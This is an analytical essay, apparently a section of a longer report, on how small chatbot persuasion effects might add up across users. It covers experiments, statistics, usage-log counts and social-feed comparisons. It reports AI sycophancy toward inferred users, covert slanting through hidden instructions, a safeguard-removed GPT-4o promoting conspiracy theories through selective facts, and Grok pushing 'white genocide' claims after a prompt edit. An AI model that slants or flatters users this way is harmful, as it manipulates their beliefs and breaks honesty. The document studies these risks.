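The estimate of 60,000 votes assumes that the message had no effect on users whom the researchers could not match, for instance because they used a nickname on Facebook. If it had worked equally well on all 60 million recipients, it would have produced 234,000 votes. The estimate is also uncertain because of chance. The 95% interval for the effect runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points, so the 60,000 votes could be anything from 9,000 to 114,000.

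Despite including 61 million people, Facebook's experiment was imprecise because only 1% of users received no message, and the precision of a comparison depends largely on the size of the smaller group. With equal groups, the margin of error would have been about a fifth as large. Platforms have a reason to keep control groups small, since they want most users to have the same experience.

In 2012, turnout was 74.08% among users who received the messages and 73.91% among the 150,000 who did not. The 0.17-point difference was too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, the estimate rose to 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They calculated that the messages directly produced about 90,000 votes, more than in 2010, because Facebook had grown.

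Facebook had also sent some people a phone notification about the election, which made some of them log in. Users who logged in after a notification were not comparable to those who logged in without one, a problem any developer could face. The researchers therefore had to analyse everyone assigned to each group, including people who never opened Facebook that day, so the 0.24 points is an intention-to-treat effect.

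A chatbot developer could copy this design by leaving a new model's behaviour unchanged for 1% of users. Measuring the result would be harder, because American voting records show who voted but not whom they voted for. The developer would have to survey its users, and those who answer might differ from those who don't.

### How many people a small effect requires

An experiment's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With two equal groups and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they need roughly this many people:

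people per group = 15.7 ÷ (effect in SD)²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. The open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues moved opinion by 0.36 SD, which takes about 120 people per group to detect. Detecting the covert chatbot's effect of 0.034 SD takes about 13,600 per group.

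Velez and colleagues had only 2,566 respondents in total for that comparison. They got as close as they did because they had already measured each person's opinion of universal basic income up to six times before the covert arguments began. Most of the variation in people's final answers reflects lasting differences between them, so someone who liked the policy all summer will probably still like it in the autumn. Researchers can remove whatever variation they can predict from earlier answers and look for the chatbot's effect in what remains.

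Adjusting for earlier answers reduces the number of people needed by the share of the variation that those answers predict. Velez and colleagues report a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.018 SD, compared with about 0.040 SD if they had made no adjustment. That implies their adjustments removed about four fifths of the variation, which would reduce the number needed per group from 13,600 to about 2,800. They had fewer than half that many, so their experiment had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD on a conventional two-sided test. The smallest effect it could detect with 80% power was about 0.05 SD.

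Repeated measurements help because any single answer is partly noise. A person may misread the question or be in a bad mood, and averaging several of their answers reduces that noise. The numbers below assume a correlation of 0.8 between any two answers from the same person.

| Earlier measurements of each person's opinion | People per group needed to detect 0.034 SD |
|---|---|
| None | 13,600 |
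| One | 4,900 |
| Three | 3,600 |
| Six | 3,200 |

The first measurement provides most of the gain in precision. Later ones add less because they cannot remove the noise in the final answer, though researchers can reduce that noise by asking several questions at the end. Asking too often may also reveal the study's purpose to participants.

Yes-or-no outcomes need far more people. The standard error for the share of people on the chatbot's side was 1.36 percentage points. Detecting a one-point shift with 80% power would require a standard error of about 0.36 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the experiment would need 14.5 times as many respondents, or roughly 37,000 in total. Without the earlier measurements, it would need about 78,000.

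The yes-or-no measure is less precise partly because it ignores anyone who moves from strong to mild opposition. But votes don't register strength of opinion either, so an evaluator who cares about elections can't simply avoid the measure. Velez and colleagues paid up to $42 per person for eight weeks of use and a final survey. At that rate, 37,000 participants would cost about $1.5 million. Few universities could afford that for one study of one policy, but a large AI company could.

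### Multiplying effect by exposure

In a 2024 study in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the total effect of Facebook stories in putting Americans off COVID-19 vaccines during the first three months of 2021. They did this without running an experiment on the platform.

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how researchers estimated the total effect of vaccine headlines on Facebook users. The researchers showed headlines from 130 vaccine stories to thousands of people and measured how each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated. Other participants rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. The researchers used this pattern to predict the effect of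 each of the 13,206 widely viewed vaccine links, then multiplied each prediction by the number of Facebook users who had seen the link.

Each view of a link that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered vaccination intentions more than a view of an unflagged story that cast doubt on the vaccine, but flagged links received only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while the unflagged stories lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. One *Chicago Tribune* story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, received more than six times as many views as all the flagged links combined.

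Facebook had about 233 million American users, so a fall of 2.28 percentage points means about 5.3 million fewer people intended to get vaccinated. Not everyone acts on an intention, and the researchers' exploratory estimate is that up to 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen these stories.

These totals depend on large assumptions. The calculation applies effects measured in surveys, where people pay attention to each headline, to Facebook, where they may scroll past it. It also adds up the effects of successive headlines, although the twentieth alarming story probably changes a reader's mind less than the first.

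The estimate that unflagged stories did 46 times as much harm as flagged links is more trustworthy than the estimated totals. If Facebook users paid only a tenth as much attention as survey participants, both totals would be ten times too large, but the ratio would stay the same. The true ratio could be lower if each additional story had less effect, because users saw far more of the unflagged stories. But even if the estimate for unflagged stories were ten times too high and the one for flagged links were correct, the unflagged stories would still have done more than four times as much harm. Fact-checking may still have been useful, because Facebook limits the spread of posts that its fact-checkers rate false, which may be one reason so few people saw the flagged links.

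An evaluator could study a chatbot in the same way. They would collect its typical answers on a subject, measure the effects of a sample in an experiment, predict the effects of the rest, and multiply each effect by how often users receive that answer. The answers with the largest total effect might, like the *Tribune* headline, be accurate but slanted, and so common that even a very weak effect adds up.

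The experimental step is essential because people's ratings of how persuasive messages seem rarely match how much those messages change minds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings to classify the political persuasion risk of its o1 model. Allen and colleagues also used ratings, but only after checking which ones predicted real changes in the experiment.

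### The persuasion rate

Economists often want to compare persuasion across very different settings, such as a doorstep visit and a television channel. They use the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and were not already going to do what it recommends. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, give the formula:

persuasion rate = (*y*T − *y*C) ÷ [(*e*T − *e*C) × (1 − *y*0)]

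Here *y*T and *y*C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the message recommends, *e*T and *e*C are the shares who receive the message, and *y*0 is the share who would do it without any message. If *y*0 is unknown, researchers use *y*C instead.

In their example, a campaign sends out letters urging people to vote, and turnout rises by one percentage point. This effect is stronger than it sounds if only 10% of the treatment group received a letter and 80% of people would have voted anyway. The letters could then have changed the behaviour of only 10% × 20%, or 2%, of the group. They changed the behaviour of half of these people, so the persuasion rate is 50%.

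DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated rates for many earlier studies, including these:

| Message | Change in voting (percentage points) | Share reached | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards urging people to vote, New Haven, 1998 | 0.6 | 100% (assumed) | 1.0% |
| Doorstep visits urging people to vote, New Haven, 1998 | 2.4 | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| Unsurprising newspaper endorsement of Al Gore, 2000 | 0.5 | 100% | 2.0% |
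| Surprising newspaper endorsement of Al Gore, 2000 | 3.1 | 100% | 6.5% |
| Fox News on local cable, 1996–2000 | 0.4 | 3.7% | 11.6% |

Fox News has one of the highest persuasion rates in the table but the smallest effect on votes, because few people watched it. An evaluator can use the rate to estimate what would happen if many more people watched, but needs only the 0.4-point effect to know how many votes have already changed.

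The persuasion rate is also much less certain than the change in votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News effect*, found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 points in towns where the channel was available. They estimated that it persuaded 3% to 28% of its viewers, depending on how they measured the audience.

Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, show that the formula can also go wrong because it assumes that a message never drives anyone away. Suppose 50 of 100 people support a policy, and a message wins over ten opponents but loses five supporters. The net gain is five among 50 opponents, so the formula gives a rate of 10%, although the message persuaded 20% of the opponents. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) explains that if backlash is possible, the formula gives only the lowest value that the true rate could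 have.

The formula also assumes that the people who receive a message are like everyone else. Suppose 90% of a town would vote anyway, and a message reaches only 5% of residents, all of them non-voters. If it persuades half of them, turnout rises by 2.5 points. The formula then gives a persuasion rate of 0.025 / (0.05 × 0.1), or 500%, which is impossible.

Jun and Lee recommend reporting a range instead. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, even if nobody reacts against the letters, the turnout figures and the share of people reached are compatible with any population-wide persuasion rate from 5% to 100%. The range is this wide because the 90% who never received a letter might have been much easier or harder to persuade than the 10% who did. A developer should be similarly careful about assuming that people who already discuss politics with its chatbot respond like those who don't.

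### The cost of a vote

Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs roughly $50 to $75. It comes from Chen, Kalla and colleagues, who combined survey experiments with small trials of how much it costs to get people talking to a chatbot. They tested older models than they did in their later benchmark.

In the first experiment, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for lower college fees for immigrants without legal status by about 13 percentage points. About five points remained five weeks later, and the researchers used this lasting effect in their calculations.

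They then tried three ways of finding people to talk to. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, which led to 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including $0.05 for running the model. If one conversation in 20 wins a vote, a vote costs $74. The cost per vote fell to $53 when they also offered people $1 to take part, and was $48 on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

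For the video, they started from a price of $50 per 1,000 showings of an advertisement before a YouTube video. They asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain in ordinary viewing. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, which reduced the effect from five percentage points to 0.05 and gave a cost of $100 per vote.

They made no such reduction for the chatbot, and acknowledge that this could overstate its effect. The choice decides the result:

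| Share of the survey effect that survives in ordinary use | Cost per vote, video | Cost per vote, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Video 1%, chatbot 100% (as published) | $100 | $48–74 |
| Video 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
| Both 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

The simulation is weak evidence that chatbots are a cheaper way to win votes, because it has no good reason to apply the 99% discount to the video but not to the chatbot. A discount that large is not absurd for the video, given how little campaign advertising achieves. The right discount for a chatbot might be smaller, since people who click on an invitation to chat may pay more attention than people waiting for a video to start. Newer models are also more persuasive.

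Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence about scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 130 million American adults saw the invitation and responded at the same rate, and one conversation in 20 won a vote, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes. Recruiting everyone in the United States who was active on Prolific would add another 5,500.

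These figures apply to a campaign that has to find an audience. A company that slants its own popular assistant pays nothing for its users' attention, so the number of people who raise the subject limits its influence much more than money does.

### Counting harms in usage logs

Developers can find out how often people raise a subject by studying their own conversation records. They usually have a language model label a sample of conversations, then calculate the share with a given label. Multiplying that share by the total number of conversations or users gives an estimate for the whole service.

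In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might be distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. It found that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a false belief. At that rate, 100 million conversations would include about 77,000 such cases.

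In February 2026, Anthropic began letting outside groups study its logs. One of them is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, and Claude answers them about each conversation in a sample. This lets outsiders measure how common something is, although they depend on Anthropic for access.

False alarms are the main difficulty in measuring rare harms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a labelling model catches 90% of harmful conversations but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990, so the apparent rate would be almost 11 times the true one. An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct for them, but a small mistake in those rates can greatly distort the result. If the evaluator thought the model wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless conversations rather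 than 1%, the corrected estimate would be about twice the true rate.

Small counts add to the uncertainty about rare events. Anthropic's election figures, published in October 2026, came from 250,000 conversations, and the 0.01% that asked for a voting recommendation amount to only about 25. Given sampling error alone, the true share could easily be anywhere from 0.006% to 0.015%.

How a category is defined can matter even more. In the same data, the broad category of politics, public policy and social issues was more than ten times as large as the category of elections and voting. An evaluator who multiplies a persuasive effect by exposure could therefore get a total ten times larger by choosing the broader category.

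Exposure also changes as elections approach. *Free Systems' Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of earlier data, found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations, and that only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. But the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% in states that held primary elections in May. An estimate from a month with little political activity would understate exposure just before an election, when persuasion has the least time to fade before people vote.

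Logs cannot show what a chatbot caused. Many of the people who mentioned suicide to ChatGPT would have been thinking about it anyway, and OpenAI's figure does not show whether the conversations helped or harmed them. A count of slanted answers measures exposure. Estimating how many minds those answers changed also requires an experiment, and the estimate is only as reliable as the less reliable of the count and the experiment.

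### When users influence each other

An ordinary experiment relies on the assumption that a message affects only the people who receive it. If the message also affects the control group, which statisticians call interference, comparing the two groups no longer gives the total effect.

Facebook's voting experiment shows how large the error can be. Since 98% of users saw the message with their friends' pictures, nearly all the friends of people in the control group saw it. If those friends encouraged them to vote, turnout also rose in the control group. Both groups were influenced almost equally by their friends, so comparing their turnout would not reveal that influence.

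Bond and colleagues measured this influence by comparing users who had a particular friend in the message group with users whose friend was in the control group. Ordinary Facebook friends made no difference to turnout, but each close friend who saw the message made a user 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. The researchers identified close friends by how often two people interacted on the site. Users had about ten close friends on average, and the researchers estimate that these friendships produced 280,000 additional votes, more than four times the direct effect.

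Friends tend to be alike, so the usual margins of error would be too small. Instead, the researchers ran many simulations that kept the network and everyone's behaviour fixed, reassigned the messages at random, and recalculated the effect. The reassigned messages could not have affected behaviour, and 95% of the simulated results were between −0.181 and 0.174. The actual result, 0.224, is slightly outside that range.

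In 2012, Jones and colleagues found a smaller effect of 0.10 points for each close friend, which implies another 180,000 votes. The replication makes it unlikely that the first result was a fluke. The size of the effect is less certain, partly because the researchers had to choose who counted as a close friend. They included the top fifth of friendships in 2010 and roughly the top tenth in 2012.

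A comparison of individuals will usually understate a chatbot's total effect if its users repeat its arguments to friends, and will overstate that effect if users irritate their friends into taking the opposite view. Interference can also occur without any conversation, for example when someone in the control group reads an article that a journalist drafted with the slanted chatbot.

One remedy is to assign whole towns to each version of a chatbot, since most close friends live near each other. This reduces statistical power because people in the same town have similar opinions, so each additional resident adds less information. The sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of participants per town and *ρ* measures how similar opinions are within a town. With 1,000 participants per town and a *ρ* of 0.01, the factor is about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.034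 SD without earlier measurements would then take about 150,000 people, or 150 towns, in each group.

The Fox News study compared towns too, so its estimate includes any influence that viewers had on their neighbours. But cable companies decided which towns got the channel. As Jun and Lee note, the study relies on the assumption that the companies' choices were as good as random once the researchers had accounted for other differences between towns.

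### When there is no unexposed group

Every experiment so far had a group that did not receive the message. Once a developer has released a slanted model to everyone, no such group exists among its users. People who have never used a chatbot are a poor substitute because they probably differ from users in age, education and politics. Comparing opinion before and after the release would also capture the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime.

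Even a well-designed experiment may lack the right control group. The design used by Velez and colleagues isolates the effect of the hidden instruction, but any slant the chatbot learned in training would be the same in both groups and cancel out. Such a test would show no effect from that slant even if it moved every user's opinion by five points.

Developers can create a temporary control group by releasing a new model gradually and choosing at random who gets it first. Researchers without access to the model could pay a random group of people to stop using chatbots for a few weeks. But the participants' opinions might not return to what they would have been if they had never used chatbots, and they would still live among people who use them. Neither approach shows what public opinion would be like if the technology did not exist.

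### Outcomes without an agreed scale

Some of the harms that worry people most are changes in attitudes, such as trust in elections, which are harder to measure than votes or vaccinations. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to choose from a few ordered answers, then giving each answer a number and averaging the numbers. This average can be misleading.

Whether a chatbot appears to raise or lower average trust can depend on the numbers assigned to survey answers. Suppose a survey offers three answers: low, medium and high trust. In the control group, 20% choose low, 60% medium and 20% high. Among the chatbot's users, the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. If the answers count as 1, 2 and 3, average trust is the same in both groups. If high trust counts as 5 instead of 3, the chatbot raises the average from 2.4 to 2.6. If the answers count as 1, 4 and 5, it lowers the average from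 3.6 to 3.4. The survey doesn't show which numbers are right. An evaluator can avoid choosing them by reporting the share of people who gave each answer, but must then decide whether the harm of more people having low trust outweighs the benefit of more people having high trust.

Expressing effects in standard deviations doesn't make them comparable across countries, because the same change in trust looks twice as large where answers vary half as much. Standard deviations also don't measure how much harm a change does. A fall of 0.05 standard deviations in trust might make no practical difference, or it might lead a few thousand more people to reject an election result.

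Evaluators may not know which direction of change is harmful. If officials have mishandled an election, a chatbot that accurately describes what they did will lower trust, and one that reassures everybody will raise it. An evaluator therefore has to know how trustworthy the election was before treating a fall in trust as harm.

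## Whether small shifts add up, cancel out or fade

Multiplying a per-user effect by the number of users can greatly overestimate the total effect if the changes cancel out or fade before they matter. It can also greatly underestimate the total if the changes build up over time or users pass them on to other people.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users and changes the minds of 1% of them, or 10,000 people, about a proposed tax. If they all turn against the tax, it loses 10,000 supporters. If each change is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, nearly all of them cancel out. The net change then has a standard deviation of only 100 people, the square root of 10,000.

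| Direction of the changes | Net change, 1 million users | Net change, 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| All one way | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 60% one way, 40% the other | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 51% one way, 49% the other | 200 | 20,000 |
| Each at random | 0, give or take 100 | 0, give or take 1,000 |

When an AI pushes users in the same direction, the total shift grows in proportion to the number of users, whereas random, independent shifts mostly cancel out and their net effect grows only with the square root of that number. If 100 million users each shift by the same amount, a 51–49 split between two opposing directions produces a net shift about 200 times as large as chance typically would.

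When an experiment measures the average change in support, shifts in opposite directions already cancel out in that average. Velez and colleagues instead had their chatbot argue against each person's own view, so calculating a total change in support from their result requires knowing which side a real chatbot would take with each user.

### Whether chatbots lean the same way

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models two political quizzes and 1,540 questions from Pew opinion surveys. All six, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaned left on both quizzes and on the survey questions. On the 500 survey questions that most divide Americans, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time.

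When the researchers added a sentence claiming that the person asking was a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell to 14–43%. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85–93%. Törnberg and Schimmel think that the models adjust to whoever seems to be asking, and that a bare list of survey questions suggests the person asking is a left-leaning academic. When the researchers asked the models which answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

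If users reveal nothing about their politics, these models would push most of them slightly to the left, and the pushes would add up. The models would lean towards each person's own side if users revealed their politics, so many of the pushes would cancel out. The cancelling would be incomplete if, for example, a third of users seemed to be Democrats, a third seemed to be Republicans and a third gave no clue. At the midpoint of each range, about 64% of answers would still be closer to Democrats.

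But people seldom give a chatbot a multiple-choice survey. *IssueBench* (2025) tests models with nearly 2.5 million realistic writing requests, made by combining 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates from real conversations. On 20 of the issues, every model was closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. Audits like this measure which way a model's answers lean, but not whether the answers change anyone's mind.

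In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether a chatbot that adapts to its users pushes their decisions further apart. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided with or without a chatbot's advice. The chatbot was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and favoured their existing views. It gave 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it.

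Even so, the advice brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 SD closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the advice would push these people apart. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot brought people together less, but still left them no further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learn from the arguments while discounting the flattery.

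Convergence counts against the idea that chatbots have no net effect because they only confirm what each user already thinks. But it doesn't prove that they push users in the same direction, because two groups can move toward each other without changing the overall average. Convergence may also be weaker where party loyalty is involved, since Hewitt and colleagues found no narrowing of the gap between Democrats and Republicans after chats about policy.

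### Writing with a slanted assistant

A chatbot can also influence people by helping them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The suggestions changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

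*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, extends this work with two experiments involving 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools while an autocomplete tool offered phrases in favour of it. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the tool's side on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Showing people a list of the same arguments before they started writing had less effect.

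The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the position the suggestions favoured. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced, and warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

A half-point shift is about as large as the effect of the open conversation about UBI in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, so it is large for a tool that never openly argues with anyone. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions soon after the task, and they chose both the topic and the slant. An assistant that mostly completes emails about meetings would have few chances to shift opinions.

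### Whether AI makes opinions more alike

Writing assistance can also affect people who never use it, because they read the result. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), British adults wrote a paragraph about a political proposal, then edited an AI-written version until it reflected their opinion. The writers preferred the AI version in 63% of cases. Other people rated both paragraphs without knowing which was the AI version.

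Writers who used AI seemed more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more confident (by 7.8 points). They also seemed more like one another on 22 of 29 measures. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT had similar effects, and no two of them produced significant distortions in opposite directions on any measure, so switching from one to another would make little difference. Warnings did not change how often people edited or preferred the AI text. Readers found AI writing more persuasive when it was more distorted.

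Making everyone sound more extreme is not a push in one direction, but it makes the public look more divided than it is.

By contrast, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people who relied heavily on AI to write an essay were 69% more likely to produce one that took no side. The two results may differ because Röttger and colleagues gave the model each writer's opinion to work from. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also found that when different models edited essays about self-driving cars, they moved the essays in the same direction, towards supporting the cars, which is closer to a common push.

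Other studies find that AI makes people's writing more alike, but they don't test whether it changes political views. *Technohybridism* (2026) reviews several, including one by Doshi and Hauser in which AI-generated ideas made individual stories more creative but more similar to each other. In another, by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Most of this research covers a single session. People who write alike can still disagree, so the findings are better evidence of a narrower public debate than of a shift in public opinion.

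How much a shared chatbot narrows debate may depend on who else its users talk to. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found in a computer simulation that a neutral model had more influence in groups whose members already thought alike, possibly because it introduced a view they would not otherwise have heard. A shared chatbot could therefore make views more alike across a population but more varied within some groups.

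### One change that reached every user

A company can quickly change what all its chatbot's users see, as happened in May 2025 with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Grok's replies on the social network X then began to include claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever the question. 404 Media reported in *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) that one such reply went to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

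The replies lasted only a few hours, and users noticed them the same day. By the following night, xAI had reversed the change and said it was unauthorised. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. A single edit had altered the answers to many people's unrelated questions at once, which is the extreme case of pushing users in the same direction.

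People noticed quickly because the claims had nothing to do with their questions and Grok's replies on X were public. If Grok had slanted only its answers to questions about South Africa, and only in private chats, users would have had little reason to suspect anything. Nobody knows how many subtler changes have gone unnoticed, so the known cases can't show how long a typical change lasts.

The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI blamed an earlier incident in February on the same cause, and that the company has since published Grok's system prompts. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders spot a changed instruction but would not reveal a slant that comes from training. It also didn't prevent another failure. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed another instruction in July after Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler".

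### Rivals, suspicion and corrections

Competition could cancel out a slant. If two equally persuasive chatbots push in opposite directions and split a million users 60–40, the net change falls from 10,000 people to 2,000. But this works only if rivals lean in different directions, and the six models Törnberg and Schimmel tested did not. Their test left out Grok, whose owner has publicly criticised other chatbots as "woke".

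If rival chatbots leaned in different directions, users might choose the one that agrees with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), the 1,000 participants preferred models that shared their opinions, and rated those models as more trustworthy and persuasive. This sorting would make a large shift in average opinion less likely, because each chatbot would mostly talk to people who already agreed with it. It could also leave the two sides further apart.

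Users may abandon a product that seems biased, as some participants in the UBI experiment were inclined to do, but only if they notice the bias. Suspicion can also weaken persuasion among those who stay. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic misconceptions, some of the 2,144 participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. This reduced the effect of the chat by 28%. The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%, and participants who had seen the warning argued back more.

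This warning may have worked where warnings about writing assistants failed because it identified the chatbot with a political opponent. It reduced the effect by 28%, which would turn 10,000 changed minds into 7,200. That is a much smaller correction than the one for direction. The warning reduced persuasion even though the chatbot had been instructed to be truthful, which suggests that distrusting all chatbots would make people harder to inform as well as harder to mislead.

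Corrections can do more, at least when they come quickly. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

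This is close to the best case for a correction, because it came immediately and reached everyone who had been misled. If a slanted chatbot changed 10,000 people's minds and a correction reached only a tenth of them, the correction could change back at most 1,000. A correction also needs a false claim to rebut. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by about 4.6 points, partly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

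But false beliefs may spread less readily than true ones. In another of their experiments, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the chat and said how likely they were to share it. Chats against the theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Chats in favour of it raised that share by no more than 9 points with any of four newer models, and none of the increases was statistically significant. This matters because a message can have more effect through what people tell their friends than it has directly, as in Facebook's voting experiments. A chatbot that privately convinces many people of a conspiracy theory might therefore influence other people less than those beliefs alone would suggest.

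### Fading and repetition

Most of the effect of a single conversation disappears within a month or two. Regular chatbot use can renew it, so the total shift depends on how much of the effect of each conversation remains when the next one begins.

Suppose a chatbot moves its users by one point each month, and 40% of whatever has built up remains a month later. The total after many months is:

1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 points

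Twelve months of pushes therefore add up to 1.7 points, not 12. But this formula probably makes old effects fade too fast. It leaves only 1% of a push after five months, whereas Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found about 14% left after five to ten. If 14% of each push never faded and the rest faded quickly enough to leave 40% of the whole push after one month, the total would reach 2.9 points after a year and keep rising by 0.14 points a month. The two assumptions give fairly similar answers over an election campaign but not over a decade.

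Both calculations assume that the twelfth push works as well as the first. The UBI experiment included too few covert arguments to test this. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested repetition more intensively, but on a task far from politics. Participants judged 300 times whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and saw a biased AI's answer each time. They changed their answer in 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed, and their own judgements became more biased. People have less reason to resist an AI's judgement of strangers' faces than its arguments about a tax they would have to pay.

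### Experiments on social media feeds

The closest long-running comparison is with the software that chooses which posts people see on social media, which, like a chatbot, can push millions of people in the same direction every day. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 American X users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on one of two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The other used X's algorithm to choose and order posts, and showed conservative posts more often.

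Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD more conservative (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). This is more than three times the covert chatbot's effect on opinions about UBI over a similar period. The switch did not change which party people supported or how they felt about the other side. The algorithm showed more conservative content to Democrats as well as to others, but Democrats' views hardly moved, so pushing everyone in the same direction doesn't necessarily shift everyone's views.

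Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after they switched. But the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and may have differed from those who started on the algorithmic feed in ways the researchers could not measure.

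Their explanation could account for an earlier null result. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta switched Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. If the algorithm's influence lasts after the algorithm is removed, an experiment that removes it won't detect that influence, and the null result wouldn't show that feeds have little political influence. A study that paid people to stop using chatbots would have the same problem.

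A feed is also an imperfect comparison for a chatbot, because it shows people political posts whether or not they ask for them and lets them follow the accounts that post them. A chatbot might have a similar lasting effect if it kept recommending the same newspapers or remembered its earlier arguments, but no experiment has shown this.

### Findings that would favour each side

| Question | Would favour adding up | Would favour the sceptics |
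|---|---|---|
| Direction | Popular chatbots slant their answers to real users the same way | Slants differ between chatbots or follow each user's own politics |
| Duration | Effects grow with use, or change which sources people rely on | Effects fade within weeks, even with regular use |
| Detection | Slants last for months before anyone notices | Outsiders expose slants within days, and users leave |
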